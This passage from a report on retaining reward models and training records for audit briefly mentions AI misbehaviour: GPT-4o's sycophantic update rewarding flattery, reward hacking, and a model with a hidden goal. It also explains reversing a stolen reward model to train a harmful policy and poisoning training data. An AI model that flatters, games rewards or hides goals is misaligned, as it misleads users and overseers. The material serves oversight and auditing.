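That definition also affects security. The safety framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights, but the law defines a model weight as a parameter in a frontier model. A developer could apparently comply while guarding its reward models less carefully than its policy models, though a general-purpose model that grades replies could still be covered.

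New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the same five-year rule for redacted information. An earlier version of the act required an annual independent audit, and developers had to keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The audit would have examined safety protocols, and nothing in that description suggests that auditors would have received the networks used in training. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final law has no such audit.

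| Rule | Training records it covers | How long developers keep them |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XI | A description of methods, design choices and data | No period given |
| EU code, transparency | A short description of the same matters | 10 years after the model goes on the market |
| EU code, safety and security | Descriptions of evaluations and safety measures | 10 years after the model goes on the market |
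| EU code, serious incidents | Whatever the developer gathers about the cause | At least 5 years |
| California SB 53 | None, apart from redacted parts of published documents | 5 years |
| New York RAISE Act | Apparently the same as California | 5 years |

### Reward Reports

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) argued that designers and regulators lacked ways to audit reinforcement learning systems before and after deployment. It proposed a document describing what a system optimizes, to complement existing documentation for models and datasets.

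*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a template with six sections. Developers explain how they designed the reward, how they weighted its parts, how often they retrain each component, and any known cases of reward hacking. They also describe any "intermediate model", such as a value function or reward function. The EU's form has no question that specific. A changelog records each later change and the reason for it, and developers decide in advance which events should make them revisit the report.

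Such a changelog for GPT-4o's sycophantic update would have recorded that OpenAI was adding a signal based on users' ratings, and how much weight it had. The entry alone wouldn't have shown that the ratings favored flattery, but a reviewer would have known what to test.

The Reward Reports team wrote examples for Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, with help from its designers, and for DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, a movie recommendation dataset and a traffic-control project. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) later presented Reward Reports as a way to document systems that change after deployment. The project then seems to have become inactive, and its team page still lists Nathan Lambert as joining DeepMind Robotics for the summer of 2021. One likely reason for the inactivity is that a good report takes continuing work and reveals details that competitors would like to have,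 and no law requires one.

Even in a complete report, developers can describe only the errors they know about. Nobody at Skywork would have thought to write down that its reward model rewarded triple spaces between words. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy could discover this because they had the network.

### What a saved network makes possible

A saved reward model can score text that didn't exist when training ended. That matters when someone discovers an unwanted behavior late, as in OpenAI's goblin investigation, because old scores alone can't isolate the effect of a single word.

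The search may have to go back several models, because developers fine-tune new models on old models' replies. Suppose a lab releases a model every two years, trains each one partly on its predecessor's replies, and keeps each in service for two years. If the lab deletes the first model's reward model five years after the first model's release, the third model will still be in use, and any bias it inherited from the first will be harder to trace. A retention period that lasts until all models descended from the original have retired would work better than a fixed number of years from release.

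Saved reward models also let a lab compare successive versions. It could run the same paired tests on each one and see whether, for example, the bonus for flattery is growing. To interpret the results, the lab has to save the KL coefficient β used with each model, because a bonus that has doubled has no more effect on the ideal policy if β has doubled too.

Outside researchers would benefit too. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, point out that anyone can probe a closed chatbot for weaknesses by talking to it, but nobody outside the lab can probe a private reward model, which may be used to train the next model. They suggest two tests. One compares the scores of potentially harmful texts with those of neutral texts, and the other searches for strings with unexpectedly high or low scores, which a policy might learn to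 exploit. Both are easier than the equivalent tests of a chatbot because a reward model outputs a number, so nobody has to read and judge a reply.

They call for open or partly open releases. A lab could also let selected auditors submit text and receive scores without giving them the weights. This would be enough for paired tests and for Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy's search, but not for methods that examine internal features. Auditors would have to trust that the scores came from the reward model the lab had used in training. To let them check this, the lab could publish a cryptographic hash of the weights before releasing the policy. The hash is a short code that would change if anyone altered the weights.

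The remaining benefit is commercial. Liu and colleagues' search needed a saved critic, and simpler ways of using the same critic worked much worse. The table shows how often the model continued a text with the intended sentiment.

| Method | Positive continuations | Negative continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 52% | 65% |
| Critic picks the best of 50 replies | 51% | 66% |
| Critic guides a search at each token | 87% | 91% |

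Guiding the search with the reward model instead of the critic gave worse results, probably because a reward model normally learns to score only finished replies. Training the policy with PPO for four times as many steps didn't match the search either. For helpful and harmless chatbots, however, the search raised the average reward only from 1.72 to 1.75. It also slows generation, by a rough estimate 100 times with the 50 simulations per token used in the sentiment tests, although reusing parts of earlier searches saves some of that time. For most chatbots, a developer probably wouldn't keep the critic for the commercial benefit alone.

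A critic saved for this purpose also has to match its policy, because it learned to predict that policy's rewards. Liu and colleagues warn that the search could produce harmful text that the policy would not write alone, especially if someone had tampered with the critic. A lab that reuses an old critic should therefore check that nobody has altered it and test the combined system as if it were a new model.

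### Theft, privacy and lawsuits

Each network a lab saves is another file that could be stolen. A reward model condenses a large number of expensive human judgments, and a competitor could use it to train its own policy. Someone who wanted a harmful model could train one to maximize the negative of the score. If the reward model scores a harmful reply 2 points below a safe one, and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.5, training to the optimal policy on the reversed score would multiply the odds of the harmful reply relative to the safe one by exp(4), or about 55, compared with the starting model.

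This adds less risk than it may seem. A thief who can reach a lab's reward models might also be able to reach its policies, which are more useful to steal. Jagadeesh and colleagues made models misbehave more widely with only ordinary fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Anyone who wants to reverse a reward model can also download an open one. The risk is greater while the lab still uses the reward model, or one built from it, to filter data or train new policies. An attacker could then look for text that the reward model overrates and try to get it into the lab's training data.

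Privacy is a stronger objection, particularly when the preferences come from users. Chen and colleagues' experiment with planted markers shows that a reward model can retain a detectable trace of documents that make up 1% of its training data. Private text is probably harder to recover from a network that outputs one number than from one that writes sentences. But Lambert, Gilbert and Zick note that some reward models can still generate text, because developers add a scoring layer to a language model without removing its ability to write.

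The preference data is much more sensitive than the network. It may contain whole conversations and information about who rated them. Data protection law in Europe generally doesn't allow companies to keep personal data for longer than they need it, and users may ask for deletion. A lab could keep the reward model and delete or anonymize the conversations, but it could then no longer find out which labels caused a bias.

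Lawyers may prefer deletion for a different reason. Courts can order a company to hand over what it has kept, and a saved reward model could show that a product's training rewarded the behavior that harmed someone. A lab that keeps these networks might therefore be easier to sue than one that deletes them. This is bad for the lab but closer to a benefit for the public. It also supports a common rule, because a voluntary policy puts the most careful labs at a disadvantage. Deletion carries legal risk too, since courts can penalize a company for destroying relevant evidence once it expects a lawsuit.

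The most practical objection is that a reward model may not explain much on its own. Training often combines several scores, and the cause of a problem may lie in how the lab combined them. In the earlier illustration of GPT-4o's problem, a change in weighting alone led training to reward flattery, so a lab that saved the two networks but not the weighting of their scores would have missed the cause. Prompt formats, length penalties and other adjustments matter in the same way.

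The training data is sometimes more informative than any grader, as it was for the teams that found the hidden goal in Marks and colleagues' model.

### What storage costs

At two bytes per parameter, a network with 70 billion parameters takes up

70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB

Storage prices vary with the provider and with how quickly the lab needs the files back. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, in line with ordinary cloud storage, storing the network costs $2.80 a month, or $336 over ten years. Slower archival storage is usually cheaper. This fits Anthropic's description of preserving weights as a small, low-cost step. Anthropic does find it expensive to keep old models available to the public, because that cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models.

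Checkpoints multiply the cost. At the same assumed price:

| What the lab keeps | Size | Cost over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights of one network | 140 GB | $336 |
| 100 checkpoints of one network | 14 TB | $33,600 |
| 100 checkpoints each of the critic and the policy | 28 TB | $67,200 |
| 100 checkpoints of one network, ready to resume training | 98 TB | $235,200 |

The last row is so large because optimizers such as Adam store extra numbers for each parameter. A common setup needs about 12 more bytes per parameter, so each checkpoint grows from 140 GB to 980 GB. An auditor who only wants to run the network doesn't need this extra data.

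Logs can be smaller or larger than the network that produced them. A million saved replies of 1,000 tokens each would take up 8 GB, at about 4 bytes of text per token plus 2 bytes each for the policy's log-probability and the critic's prediction. The reward model's scores would add only a few megabytes. If the replies were long agent tasks with 50,000 tokens each, the total would be 400 GB, nearly three times the size of the network. Storing that much for ten years would still cost only $960.

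These sums would matter little to a company that trains frontier models, though a university group might hesitate over the larger ones. Organizing and protecting the files and keeping the software working for years will probably cost more than the storage. Running the network also requires hardware. A 70-billion-parameter model at this precision doesn't fit on one 80 GB processor, so even a short paired test needs at least two processors, or a compressed copy whose scores may differ slightly.

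### How much to keep

A lab can keep only some of this material. The main options differ more in what investigators can learn and how much private data they involve than in cost.

| Level | What investigators can do | What they still can't do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs, scores and settings | Measure which traits earned reward, and how they spread during training | Score new text | Replies may contain private information from prompts |
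| Also the final reward model | Run paired tests and automated searches, and compare generations | Find out which labels caused a bias, or test a critic as it was earlier in training | Theft of the network |
| Also checkpoints and preference data | Retrain without suspect labels, and test the critic and policy as they were at a given step | Undo the effects on models already released | Exposure of users' and labelers' data |

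Labs should at least keep training logs, because nothing done later can replace them. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick complain that work on training from human feedback often reports only a final accuracy and omits the learning curves that other reinforcement learning research usually includes. A lab that logged scores and token probabilities throughout a run could calculate how strongly training favored a trait at each stage, as Soubki and colleagues did. It should save a random sample of replies as well as the highest-scoring ones, because the calculation compares replies that gained probability with replies that lost it.

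Archiving the final reward model costs little and makes many more tests possible. Since a reward model normally stays fixed while the policy trains, one copy is enough for each round of training. The lab should also save the model's settings and a few hundred example replies with their original scores. If the restored network gives those replies the same scores years later, investigators will know they have set it up correctly.

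Critics need different treatment because they change throughout training. An early critic's error may influence the policy and then be corrected before training ends, so keeping only the final critic could hide the error. Logged predictions and rewards are enough to calculate explained variance at every step. But to find out whether the critic predicted too much reward for flattery at step 500, investigators need both the critic and the policy from that step. They need the policy to finish the test replies so that they can see what reward those replies would have earned.

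For most runs, it would be sensible to save a handful of such pairs from early in training, when critics tend to be least accurate, and a few from later. Saving 100 would be excessive. The pairs are most worth keeping when λ is below 1 or the critic shares layers with the policy, because the critic's errors can then bias what the policy learns. With a separate critic at λ = 1, logs would usually be enough.

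For many current models, the important thing to save is whatever graded the replies, rather than a separate reward model. If a general model graded them, the lab needs the exact version of that model and the full grading instructions. Keeping that version can be difficult when another company runs the model and may retire it, so saved scores matter more then. If a rule-based checker provided the reward, the lab needs its code and test cases, which take up little space. If the policy graded its own replies, as DeepSeek-V4 did on tasks that were hard to check, the lab needs checkpoints of the policy from during training, because the released version may judge replies differently.
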